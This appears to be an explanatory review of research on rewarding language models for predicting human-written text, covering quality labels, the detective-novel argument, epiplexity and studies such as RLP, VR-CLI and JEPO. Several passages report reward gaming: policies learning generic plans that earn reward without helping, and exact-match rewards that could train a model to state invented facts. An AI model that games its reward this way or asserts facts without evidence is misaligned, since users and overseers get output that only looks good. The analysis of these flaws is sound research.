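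The label therefore has the same weakness as selection. If the label correlates at 0.5 with true quality, asking for the top 1% by label gives an average true quality 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, the same as keeping only those texts would. Labeling keeps the other 99% of the data available for training, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, tested labels on a large scale. A language model rated documents for style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, then gave each an overall label from "low" to "high". The researchers put the label in front of the document and trained as usual. In a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, labelling the mathematical and programming texts, about 15% of the data, raised the average on eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7 and the score on a set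 of school mathematics problems from 35.8 to 50.2.

In a separate experiment on mathematics and programming texts, the model trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary one when the prompt contained no label. The training had changed what the model could do, but the improvement appeared only when the prompt used a label to request it.

Cui and colleagues compared labelled with unlabelled training on the same texts, so their results don't show that labelling beats discarding. They chose the prompt's label from all five levels instead of always asking for the top one. Their tests covered mathematics, programming, knowledge and reading comprehension, but not essays or stories. Gains were smaller in fine-tuning, where the examples were already of high quality. Average scores rose by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points on three fine-tuning collections.

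Small gains on selected data are a concern for anyone who wants to distinguish exceptional texts from good ones. When nearly all the texts are strong, a judge that rates them one at a time gives most of them similar scores. Cui and colleagues instead had the judge compare texts in pairs, with seven comparisons per text, and turned the results into labels. This raised the average from 45.4 to 46.1 on one of the three collections.

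Other experiments give mixed results on whether quality labels help. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that labelling documents with their web addresses sped up pretraining by as much as 33%, and that prompting with a suitable address improved results further. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses helped but quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores helped only when they were fine-grained. Cui and colleagues' labels had only five levels and still worked, so fineness can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the label has to appear in the prompt as well as in training.

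Labels can also weaken a skill that reconstruction needs. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with labels that revealed which rules had produced each text. On some tasks the labelled models did worse because they were less able to infer the hidden rules from a short passage. A policy completing an essay must similarly infer what the author is trying to argue, and it gets less practice at this when a label reveals part of the answer.

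The judge is another weak point for literary work. *Aligning Autoresearch* found a judge bias towards fluent model prose. If a judge with this bias assigned the labels, asking for the highest quality could produce more of the smooth, clichéd writing that experts rejected in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study.

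## Why predicting a text can take more ability than writing it

Choosing better references changes whose writing the policy has to recover, but the ceiling argument also assumes that recovering a passage takes no skill beyond what its author used to write it. This is clearly false for some texts. Anyone can pick the primes 53 and 61, multiply them and write "3233 = 53 × 61". A model that has seen only "3233 =" has to find the factors. If it tries the primes in order, it needs 16 divisions to reach 53, whereas the author needed one multiplication. With primes of 300 digits, a computer can still multiply quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the factors.

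Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, uses lists of this kind in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to argue that predicting a text can require more intelligence than producing it did. This is his objection to the idea that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. He doesn't expect language models to factor very large numbers.

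His other examples are closer to ordinary writing. A scientist copies a measurement into the results section of a paper. A model that has read only the methods section has to estimate that measurement, which the researchers couldn't do with confidence before they ran the experiment. Reporters similarly record events they did not have to foresee. In these cases the hidden fact comes from the world rather than from the writer's skill, so the writer's ability doesn't limit what a model can learn from it. This partly meets Silver and Sutton's demand for rewards based on measured consequences, although the model learns only from experiments that people chose to run and write up.

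Yudkowsky also points out that people may spend hours on a text that a model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. A policy that writes a reasoning trace first is less constrained, because it can work through several possibilities before choosing one.

### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a March 2023 interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA (transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective has gathered everyone and is about to name the culprit. Sutskever argues that the better a model predicts that name, the better it has understood the book.

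He had already used the example in a 2019 talk, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes. The paper adds that the novelist may never have solved the mystery. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent clues that fit, while the reader has to work from the clues back to the murderer. The difference is like that between multiplying two primes and factoring their product.

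If the clues in a detective novel determine the culprit, a model needs some procedure for weighing evidence to reliably name culprits in novels it hasn't seen. Training stores that procedure in the model's weights, so the model may also be able to use it on other texts, such as medical case histories or accident reports. Rewarding a model for reconstructing human-written text could therefore teach it an ability that the writers never used and perhaps never had.

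Each correct step towards solving the mystery raises the policy's reward, even if the policy doesn't fully solve it. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects and the reward is the log-likelihood of the culprit's name. A policy that ignores the clues gives each suspect 25% and gets a reward of −1.39. If it works out that one innocent suspect has an alibi, it gets −1.10. Ruling out a second raises the reward to −0.69, and solving the case raises it to 0.

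### What the difficulty of a task implies

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay agrees that predicting text does not cap a model at human level, but objects to his conclusion that GPT's task is "harder than being an actual human". The commenter argues that human brains also predict what the eyes and ears will sense next, and that doing this perfectly would require understanding everything observable. Both tasks are unlimited in difficulty, so difficulty can't show which learner will become more capable.

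Yudkowsky replied that he was making only the narrower claim that being an actual human is not enough to do GPT's task. The commenter answered that this kind of comparison is weak evidence about overall ability, since a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't. The commenter also argued that a very hard task with a high reward needn't produce a smart learner. For example, nobody gets smarter because the commenter offers them a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, within five minutes.

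The commenter is right, and the point applies to reconstruction rewards. A policy learns nothing from trying to factor a 600-digit number if every attempt fails. Yudkowsky's examples show that predicting text has no ceiling at human level, but a policy progresses to harder cases only if it sometimes succeeds at slightly easier ones.

Ordinary text contains many easier cases, such as mysteries with two suspects and a single decisive clue, or products with small factors. The factoring example doesn't show whether the cases get harder gradually enough for a model to progress from these to abilities that people lack, which is an empirical question.

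The same commenter also objects that a model may learn a method either because it helps with prediction or because people have described it in writing. Detective novels often end with the detective explaining how the clues fit together. A model that picked up its reasoning from such explanations would have learned it from the authors after all.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how researchers at Anthropic studied the way its model Claude predicts line breaks in text whose lines are all roughly the same length. They found that Claude represents the character count as a position on a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line length by rotating the curve. Claude is very unlikely to have learned this technique from a description in its training texts. Though the task is small, it shows that training on prediction can produce methods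 that authors neither use nor describe.

### Shallow cues

A model might also name the culprit without weighing the clues. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) distinguishes readers who use only the clues from readers who also use outside knowledge, such as an author's favourite twists or the number of pages left. A model trained on thousands of mysteries may likewise use what it has learned from other books, such as that the least suspicious character is often guilty.

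A model that relies only on such a cue misses much of the reward it could get by using the clues. Suppose the cue identifies the right one of four suspects half the time. The model's best prediction gives that suspect 50% and each of the others about 17%, which scores −1.24 on average under a log-probability reward. Ignoring the cue scores −1.39 and solving the case scores 0, so the cue provides only about a tenth of the possible improvement. With an exact-match reward it provides a third, because always naming that suspect scores 0.5 on average instead of 0.25.

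How much a model gains from predicting the culprit's name depends on the story. Wagner and colleagues had people guess the culprit as they read, and compared them with a simulated naive reader that takes surface clues at face value. People did worse than the naive reader, or barely better, in three of six Sherlock Holmes stories but in none of five Hercule Poirot stories. The naive reader's guesses were right for 66% of the average Holmes story, including the part after the solution, compared with 36% of the average Poirot story, so the culprit may have been obvious in some Holmes stories. Predicting the name rewards little reasoning when the answer is obvious or the clues are missing. On this small sample, the Poirot stories look like better training material.

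Memory is another shortcut, as it was for the famous books in the previous section. GPT-4o correctly named the culprit in 84% of the stories in Gupta's *WHODUNIT* (2025), a test based on published mysteries, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). Replacing the characters' names lowered its performance by only about 1–3%, but a model can still recognise a famous plot when the names are changed. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) points out that the model may have seen the plots and endings during training, and that a correct name does not show which evidence led to it.

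### Arbitrary wording and missing facts

Even in a well-constructed mystery, the culprit's name is a tiny part of what the model has to predict. Most of a text's unpredictability comes from choices such as whether the detective coughs or clears his throat. Finzi and colleagues estimated that only a tiny fraction of the information in a large collection of web text consists of patterns a model can learn.

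A reward computed over a whole chapter can miss a large improvement in predicting one name. Suppose a plan raises the probability of the culprit's name from 25% to 100% in a 3,000-token chapter and changes nothing else. The chapter's perplexity then falls by 0.046%. Gurung and Lapata's scheme gives no reward for improvements below 0.05%, so the plan would receive none for solving the mystery.

In practice the gain would probably be larger, because knowing the culprit also makes the confession and the motive more predictable. The trainer can also hide only the name, or have a judge compare conclusions and ignore wording. GRPO helps too, as long as the reward has no threshold. If the arbitrary wording lowers every attempt's reward by about the same amount, subtracting the group's average removes that effect and leaves the differences in reasoning.

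Missing facts are harder to deal with. Charles Dickens died before finishing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and many writers have since supplied endings. Wagner and colleagues use the novel to show that even a reader who knew exactly how likely each possible ending was could not tell which one Dickens would have chosen. The road-pricing author might likewise have proposed buses because of a council budget that the essay never mentions and that no reader could infer from the visible text.

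A log-likelihood reward handles this reasonably well, because it favours accurate probabilities, and judging how uncertain to be is a useful skill. Under an exact-match reward, however, a policy that invents a figure for the budget will sometimes be right and earn 1, while one that writes that it can't know the figure earns 0. Over many texts, this could train a policy to state specific facts it has no evidence for.

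### Learning more than the source contains

The detective example suggests that a model could learn something absent from the process that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues tested this with data from simple programs, so that they knew exactly what those programs contained.

They measure what a model learns with a quantity they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Let X be the data and T a limit on computing time. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data within that limit, choose the one that minimises

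|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable. A series of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives heads and tails equal chances predicts it as well as possible. A string of alternating zeros and ones is low in both. Data with high epiplexity contain patterns that take a long program to exploit.

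Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Roughly, they add up how far the network's prediction error is above its final level at each step of training. A large total indicates that the network kept learning new patterns.

In one experiment, a program generated a random table with one row for each of eight symbols. Each row gave the probability of each symbol coming next. The program then used the table to write a sequence of 512 symbols. The model saw the table with some rows removed, followed by the sequence. When a row was present, the model could look up the probabilities, as the program did. When a row was missing, the model had to estimate them from what had followed that symbol earlier in the sequence.

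The model learned to do both. Its final error matched the lowest that the two methods could achieve together, and the estimated epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when all or none were. The program that wrote the sequences always had the full table, so it never estimated a row. The model had therefore learned a procedure that was not in that program.

This is consistent with the earlier result for log-likelihood, because the model's best predictions still match the source exactly. But computing those predictions from partial information can take a longer program than generating the data did, so a model can have more ability than the source even when its output is no better.

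Such learning can quickly become impractical as the task gets harder. In a harder version, Finzi and colleagues started with a row of 32 random black or white cells and applied a fixed rule four times. The model had to predict the result with some of the starting cells hidden. Each additional hidden cell doubles the number of starting rows the model may have to consider, and the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Most of the gain in ability was therefore available only when few cells were hidden, which supports the critic's point about limited learners.

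What a model learns also depends on the order in which it reads its data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which anyone can work out by playing them through. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the game had reached it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, models trained on either format solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the harder format were much better at judging which side was ahead. For reconstruction rewards, this suggests that which passage is hidden could matter as well as who wrote it, though the experiment did not test essays.

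Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. Sutskever has since become more doubtful about how well learning transfers. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A policy might become very good at solving fictional murders without getting much better at diagnosing why a machine failed.

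### Ability and display

A policy can learn an ability from its references without using that ability in its own writing. Suppose many essays on road pricing report that traffic fell by 20% in the first year of a charge and rose by 20% in the second. Half the authors carelessly conclude that traffic is back where it started, while the careful half write that it is still 4% lower, since 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The trainer hides each essay's conclusion and rewards the policy for writing one with the same meaning. The essay's earlier paragraphs contain enough slips, or enough correct calculations, to show which kind of author wrote it.

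| Policy | Reward on careful essays | Reward on careless essays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't do the calculation and always writes "back where it started" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Can do the calculation and always writes "4% lower" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Can do the calculation and writes what each author would write | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward is highest for the last policy, which knows the correct answer and can also tell when an author will get it wrong. When an essay is careless, this policy writes the same false sentence as the policy that can't do the calculation. Someone who read only those endings would think the two policies were equally bad at arithmetic.

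Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a person well enough to make that person's mistakes without becoming equally prone to error herself. Measurements of Jiao and colleagues' chess network, described in an earlier section, showed that its internal state contained information about the best move even when it predicted a weak player's blunder.

This result depends on the mixture of texts. If every author in the example were careless, the policy that can't do the calculation would also earn a reward of 1, so training would not favor learning it. Yudkowsky's critic argues that the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the process that causes it. A model may therefore make the same errors as its authors where the training texts contain no correct version.

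Writing also places demands on a model that prediction alone does not. In pretraining, and when the reward is the log-likelihood of a reference, the model predicts each token from the author's preceding words. When it writes for a user, it has to continue from its own. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay describes a related objection by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability e of introducing a mistake, a text of n tokens is free of mistakes with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1%, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, which is too pessimistic for models that check their work. Models also get practice at continuing from their own words when they are trained with rewards that score passages they wrote.

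The policy from the table writes different things for a user depending partly on the prompt. A question that contains several careless calculations may resemble the start of a careless essay, and the policy may continue carelessly. A request to check the arithmetic resembles text that is likely to continue with the correct figure. Sutskever told Huang that the first stage of training teaches a model about the world, and that later training shapes how it behaves without adding new knowledge. On this view, a trainer could bring out the correct calculation with a different reward, as a later section explains.

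Sutskever made a stronger claim in a 2023 interview with Patel. He suggested asking a sufficiently good model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if nobody like that exists. A model that has learned how people's thoughts and characters lead to their actions might extrapolate to someone more capable than any of them. But it might instead produce what ordinary authors imagine a wise person would write. A reconstruction reward can't distinguish these outcomes, because there are no texts by such a person to use as references.

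## What models learned when rewarded for reasoning that predicts text

If predicting a text can take reasoning that its author never did, rewarding a model for good predictions might teach it reasoning it can use on other tasks. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026. They had a model write a reasoning trace, rewarded it for how well it then predicted hidden text, and measured its performance on other tasks, usually science and mathematics exam questions. One group trained on novels and asked readers to compare the generated chapters.

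### How a reasoning trace earns its reward

In one of the careful essays from the previous section, the author reports that traffic fell by 20%, then rose by 20%, and ended 4% lower than it started. The trainer hides the 4% figure.

1. A copy of the model that writes no trace reads the visible text and gives the hidden "4%" a probability of 0.2.
2. The policy reads the same text and writes several traces. One multiplies 0.8 by 1.2 and gets 0.96, one only restates the topic, and one concludes that the two changes cancel out.
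3. The trainer adds each trace to the visible text and computes the probability of "4%" again. It rises to 0.9 after the multiplication, stays at 0.2 after the restatement, and falls to 0.05 after the claim that the changes cancel. The policy doesn't have to write the figure itself.
4. Each trace earns log π(y | x, z) − log π₀(y | x), where x is the visible text, z the trace, y the hidden text and π₀ the copy that predicts without a trace. The rewards are 1.50, 0 and −1.39.
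5. The trainer subtracts the group's average, 0.04, and adjusts the weights so that the multiplication becomes more probable and the claim that the changes cancel becomes less so.

The reward for a longer hidden passage is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so a trace gains reward for every token it makes easier to predict and loses some for every token it makes harder to predict.

This is the reward in *RLP*. The copy that predicts without a trace changes slowly: after each step, its new weights are an average of its old weights (99.9%) and the policy's (0.1%). If the copy never changed, it would fall too far behind the policy for a fair comparison, but if it followed the policy exactly, the difference would shrink towards zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier method, Quiet-STaR, which writes a hidden thought before every token and mixes the predictions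 made with and without it. *RLP* uses less computation by choosing one token at random from each document.

When one network writes the trace and also predicts the text, a log-likelihood reward can change its weights in two ways. Tang and colleagues write the update as

[log π(y | x, z) − v] ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z),

where v is the average log-likelihood after the group's other traces, and ∇ is the change in weights that most increases the quantity after it. The first term makes helpful traces more probable. The second makes the author's text more probable after whatever trace the policy wrote, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning with a trace in the prompt. *RLP* uses only the first term. So, in effect, do Gurung and Lapata, because their generator is frozen. Tang and colleagues use both terms in their method, JEPO, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues do the same in their comparison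 of likelihood-based rewards. The choice turns out to matter for long texts.

### Gains on science and mathematics questions

The table shows results for three rewards. Dong and colleagues' Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) rewards an exact match with the next token. Li and colleagues' method, RLPT, bases its reward on the judge's check of the next sentence. *RLP* rewards the gain in log-likelihood. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests covering many subjects, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for American school pupils.

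| Reward | Model | Hidden text | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact next token | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Competition problems with solutions | SuperGPQA | 36.1 | 39.0 |
| | | | MMLU-Pro | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| Next sentence | Qwen3-4B | Web text and mathematics questions | MMLU-Pro | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| | | | GPQA-Diamond | 31.3 | 39.4 |
| | | | AIME 2024 | 20.6 | 27.2 |
| Log-likelihood gain | Qwen3-1.7B | General pretraining text | Mathematics and science average | 30.3 | 36.0 |

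None of these tests measures how well a model predicts human text, so the gains are evidence of transfer. It is harder to establish how much reasoning the models learned from the rewards, because the models were also learning what kind of output to produce.

Dong and colleagues' results on prediction itself show how large this second effect can be. Before training, their model correctly predicted 20.4% of the hardest tokens when it answered directly, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it predicted 23.8% correctly when it reasoned first. Most of the rise from 1.4% must have come from learning an unfamiliar task, so the rise from 20.4% is the better measure of what reasoning added.

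The same problem affects one of Li and colleagues' larger gains. Their method raised a small Llama model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 16.7% to 28.3%, but guessing among the four options gets about 25%. The model probably often gave no usable answer at first, and it ended only slightly above chance. Its score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, stayed at 59.4%. The Qwen3-4B result is more convincing because that model started above chance. Both models' starting scores were measured after a round of fine-tuning that had already taught them to follow instructions.

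The choice of text also matters. Dong and colleagues trained on 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, and kept only the tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. In a worked solution, such a token is often the result of a calculation, so predicting it is close to solving part of the problem. Their model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary prose or about models that don't yet reason well.

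*RLP* provides better evidence on both points. Its models had not yet been trained in reasoning after pretraining, and its texts included academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. Training on 170 million tokens of one kind of text raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 34.2 to 41.7 with the papers, 41.6 with the textbooks and 42.1 with the web pages. (This average leaves out AIME, so it starts higher than the one in the table.) The web pages contained questions and answers, so they too were closer to a test than most writing is.

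Writing traces takes a lot of computing power, which might have explained the gains. *RLP* tested this by giving ordinary pretraining the same computing budget, enough for six billion tokens instead of 170 million. On a collection of reasoning examples, ordinary pretraining scored 38.0 and training with the reward scored 43.4.

Dong and colleagues also compared their reward with further ordinary training on the same text. On 200 test problems, ordinary training cut the model's accuracy from 51.2% to 10.7%, probably because imitating short written solutions made the model stop using the long reasoning it had learned earlier. Their reward raised accuracy from 51.2% to 56.3%, a gain of about ten problems. Most of the gap of more than 45 points between the two methods therefore comes from the damage done by ordinary training.

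### How much of the gain lasts

Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning and rewards for correct answers. If the prediction reward mainly teaches things that this later training would teach anyway, its advantage should shrink, as it does in *RLP*. Qwen3-1.7B's lead over the untreated model fell from 5.7 points to 3.2 after both had the same further training. A 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. On science questions, averaged over four sampled answers, the Nemotron model ended behind the untreated one, at 64.8 against 66.9. The gains in the overall averages survived later training but got smaller, although *RLP* describes them as compounding.

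Li and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-4B. The model scored 27.2% on AIME 2024 after training to predict sentences, almost the same as the 27.6% it scored after training directly with a checkable reward for correct answers. Using both methods in turn gave 29.9%. However, the hidden text it learned to predict included curated mathematics questions.

They also measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct, which helps separate new ability from greater consistency. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 83.6% to 87.4%, but success within eight attempts rose only from 95.0% to 95.3%. The model could already solve nearly all these problems and became more reliable. On AIME 2024, success within eight attempts rose from 40.3% to 45.3%. That suggests some new ability, but the contest has only 30 problems, so the gain is one or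 two problems.

Almost any reward might have done the same, since random rewards raised a small model's mathematics score nearly as much as a real one in Jiang and colleagues' work. The *RLP* researchers came closest to replicating Dong and colleagues' method, and their work helps test this possibility because they trained Qwen3-1.7B with both their own reward and exact match.

On competition problems, the two rewards reached averages of 43.4 and 41.7. On a mixed collection of reasoning examples, with the same number of rewarded tokens, the gain in log-likelihood reached 42.9 and exact match reached 35.7. The untrained model averaged 35.2 on the same kinds of test, so practice at writing traces was not enough by itself, and the choice of reward made a large difference. The result is also evidence against exact match outside mathematics, although the researchers were testing a rival to their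 own method and used a much smaller model than Dong and colleagues did.

*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) suggests a reason for the weak result. Unlike a mathematics problem, which has a definite answer, a text can usually continue in several valid ways, so predicting the next token is only a proxy for good reasoning. Rewarding a gain in log-likelihood is more forgiving than requiring an exact match, since a trace that makes the author's word somewhat more probable still earns some reward.

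### Planning the next chapter of a novel

None of these tests measures writing, but Gurung and Lapata's study of a method they call VR-CLI does. They bought 30 books published in 2024 or later, so that the models' pretraining data was unlikely to include them. They trained on 22 books (1,004 chapters), used four to monitor training and kept four (181 chapters) for the final test.

For each chapter, the policy received the whole previous chapter, a summary of the story so far, descriptions of three main characters and the synopsis of the coming chapter. It also received an outline of the entire book, which a summarising model had made from summaries of every chapter, including those the policy had not reached. The policy's task was therefore to turn a known sequence of events into a more detailed plan, rather than to work out the ending as a reader of a detective novel would.

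The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, cited details from this material, reasoned about them and ended with a plan. The plan received the stepped reward described in an earlier section, based on how much it lowered a frozen copy's perplexity on the real chapter.

On the test books, the trained policy's plans lowered perplexity by 1.68% for science fiction, 1.11% for fantasy, 0.91% for romance and 0.60% for historical fiction. Plans from the same model before training lowered it by 0.68%, 0.50% and 0.27% for the first three genres, but raised it by 0.33% for historical fiction, making the real chapters harder to predict.

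The frozen copy then wrote chapters from the plans. People who worked in creative writing read the story information and two versions of a chapter, and chose between them. Each comparison used 20 judgements, one for each of five chapters from each of the four test books. The table gives the probability that a reader prefers the version named first.

| Comparison | Overall | Creativity | Language | Plot | Characters |
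|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan against no plan | 76.5% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Trained plan against untrained plan | 64.7% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Untrained plan against no plan | 66.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| Trained plan against fine-tuned generator | 90.0% | 84.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 89.5% |

The most quoted result, 76.5%, combines the effect of having any plan with the effect of the training. An untrained plan beat no plan two times in three. Comparing trained plans with untrained ones isolates the effect of the reward, and the figure for that comparison is 64.7%.

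Both figures are uncertain. They match 13 and 11 wins out of 17, which would mean that three judgements in each comparison were ties. If so, the 95% confidence intervals are about 50% to 93% for the 76.5% figure and about 38% to 86% for the 64.7% figure. The training probably helped, but the second comparison is also compatible with no effect. The small sample may also explain why trained plans showed no clear advantage over no plan on plot, where a plan ought to help most.

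The 90% figure is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the fine-tuned generator had overfitted to its 22 books and often repeated itself, even after Gurung and Lapata cut the most obvious repetitions. They expect it would do better with much more text.

They also tested their central assumption, that a plan which makes the real chapter more predictable leads to a better new one. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readers' preferences. Chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this high, which gives the assumption some support. But the relationship is weak, because differences in improvement account for only about a tenth of the variation in the rankings. A policy could therefore raise its reward a lot without readers noticing a better chapter.

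The trained policy's chapters did not closely copy the real ones. A common measure of shared wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 for chapters from both trained and untrained plans, and 0.10 for chapters written without a plan. This counts against the simplest version of the ceiling argument, in which the reward can improve writing only by making its wording more like the reference. The events in the chapters may still have become more like those in the originals, which this measure would largely miss.

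With a three-billion-parameter model, the effect was smaller, and readers preferred the untrained plans for creativity and language. Gurung and Lapata suggest that larger models are better at learning useful reasoning for this task. Two model sizes are not enough to show a trend, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than either model.

### Plans that suit any book

In a follow-up paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) report that the reward led to repetitive traces and generic writing advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. An earlier section showed that the formula can reward such vague plans, and in this case a policy learned to write them.

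Their remedy is to score each plan on a second chapter, taken at random from another book:

R = I(real chapter) − γ I(other chapter),

where I is the percentage improvement in perplexity and γ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose γ is 1. Advice that makes every chapter 0.5% more predictable then earns nothing. A plan that makes the real chapter 1.5% more predictable and the other one 0.2% more predictable earns 1.3.

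The new reward roughly tripled the variety of words in the plans, raising the ratio of different words to total words from 0.046 to 0.136. Training also raised the average R on the test chapters from 0.067% to 0.666%. In new comparisons, again with 20 judgements each, readers preferred chapters from this policy to those from the untrained model and from three methods that replace part of the written reasoning with internal numerical states. The readers' ranking roughly matched the ranking by R. This further supports the link between prediction and quality, although the study compared only a few methods and R still averaged below 1%.

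The new term removes credit for features of the real chapter that most novels share, but it does not encourage a plan that is better than the author's.

### Reasoning that disappears on long answers

Gurung and Lapata's policy had to write plans because its generator was frozen and an empty plan would have earned no reward. When the same network writes the reasoning trace and predicts the text, it can instead learn the text directly and stop reasoning.

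Tang and colleagues' results looked encouraging at first. On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO used only the likelihood of the reference answer, yet it did about as well as a reward from an automatic checker with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers then tried a harder set of problems, in which the checker could not handle at least 40% of the answers. Training with the checker-based reward could use only the remaining problems, whereas JEPO used them all and did slightly better when a language model helped grade the answers the checker couldn't handle.

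For long proofs, Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes over the data. Both models assigned higher probability to unseen human proofs when trained with JEPO. The researchers did not grade proofs written by the trained models, because they considered even the best models unreliable judges of long proofs. The result therefore shows that JEPO improved prediction of human proofs, but not whether the models write better proofs.

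Tang and colleagues also removed the second term of the update, which left a method close to Gurung and Lapata's. The 70-billion-parameter model then plateaued at a worse level, but for short problems, a small weight on that term had worked best. They suggest that a trace for a short problem contains the solution, so the answer follows easily, whereas a trace for a proof is more like an outline, and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

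Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran a similar test in February 2026 with three-billion-parameter models and found that the traces almost vanished. The table shows the average trace length before and after training with the log-likelihood reward. It also lists the final perplexity of the references, next to the figure for a model fine-tuned to answer without a trace.

| Reference answers | Model | Trace before, tokens | Trace after, tokens | Perplexity with reward | Perplexity with fine-tuning |
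|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics answers | Llama | 327 | 299 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| | Qwen | 222 | 381 | 1.55 | 1.99 |
| Long proofs | Llama | 474 | 9 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| | Qwen | 226 | 5 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Replies to general instructions | Llama | 134 | 14 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| | Qwen | 84 | 17 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

About five of the remaining tokens only mark the start and end of the trace, so the models wrote almost no reasoning on proofs. Their perplexity matches that of fine-tuning because the method had turned into fine-tuning. On short answers, traces shrank early in training but recovered, and they clearly helped. The Llama model solved 43.3% of the problems with the reward and 14.4% after fine-tuning without a trace.

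Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop in trace length to the untrained models, in which the reference answer was less probable after longer traces. The reward therefore favours short traces from the start. The researchers can't fully explain why trace length recovers for short answers but not for long ones. One of their suggestions is that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally while writing it, which a short answer doesn't.

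The way the trainer scores a long text probably contributes. The model predicts each token of a proof after reading all the author's earlier tokens. By the middle of the proof, those tokens already show the approach, so a trace that worked it out in advance adds little. A short answer has no earlier steps that show the approach.

Attempts to keep the traces long did not help. A penalty for short traces preserved their length but made the predictions worse, and so did a stronger penalty for moving away from the initial model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to give the reference answers after a trace before they trained it with rewards. Its traces stayed long, but it only matched ordinary fine-tuning.

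Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO on the proofs, and the Llama model ended up with reasoning traces of 34 tokens and the same perplexity as fine-tuning gave. This is the closest the literature comes to a failed replication of JEPO, but they point out that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and smaller steps. Reasoning may help on long texts only after much more training. Nobody has yet shown that it also improves the long answers a model writes, rather than just its predictions of them.

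The problem also occurs with rewards other than likelihood, because a reward based on the outcome sustains reasoning only where reasoning improves the outcome. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes training a model to assign labels on matters of judgement, with a reward for the right label. Its reasoning traces shortened sharply after about 70 steps, because guessing the label directly earned as much reward or more.

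Some methods try to make the reasoning matter more. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Direct Reasoning Optimization gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probability varies most from one reasoning trace to another. In a detective novel, the culprit's name would get more weight than a detective's cough, whose probability hardly depends on the reasoning.

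The survey also gives the formula for another method, NOVER, which ranks traces by an adjusted perplexity that falls as the trace gets longer. If the reference has a perplexity of 3 after both a 10-token trace and a 100-token trace, the adjusted values are about 1.39 and 1.22, so the longer trace ranks higher although it predicts no better. This adjustment works against the collapse, but it could also reward padding.

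### Comparing a model with the authors of its references

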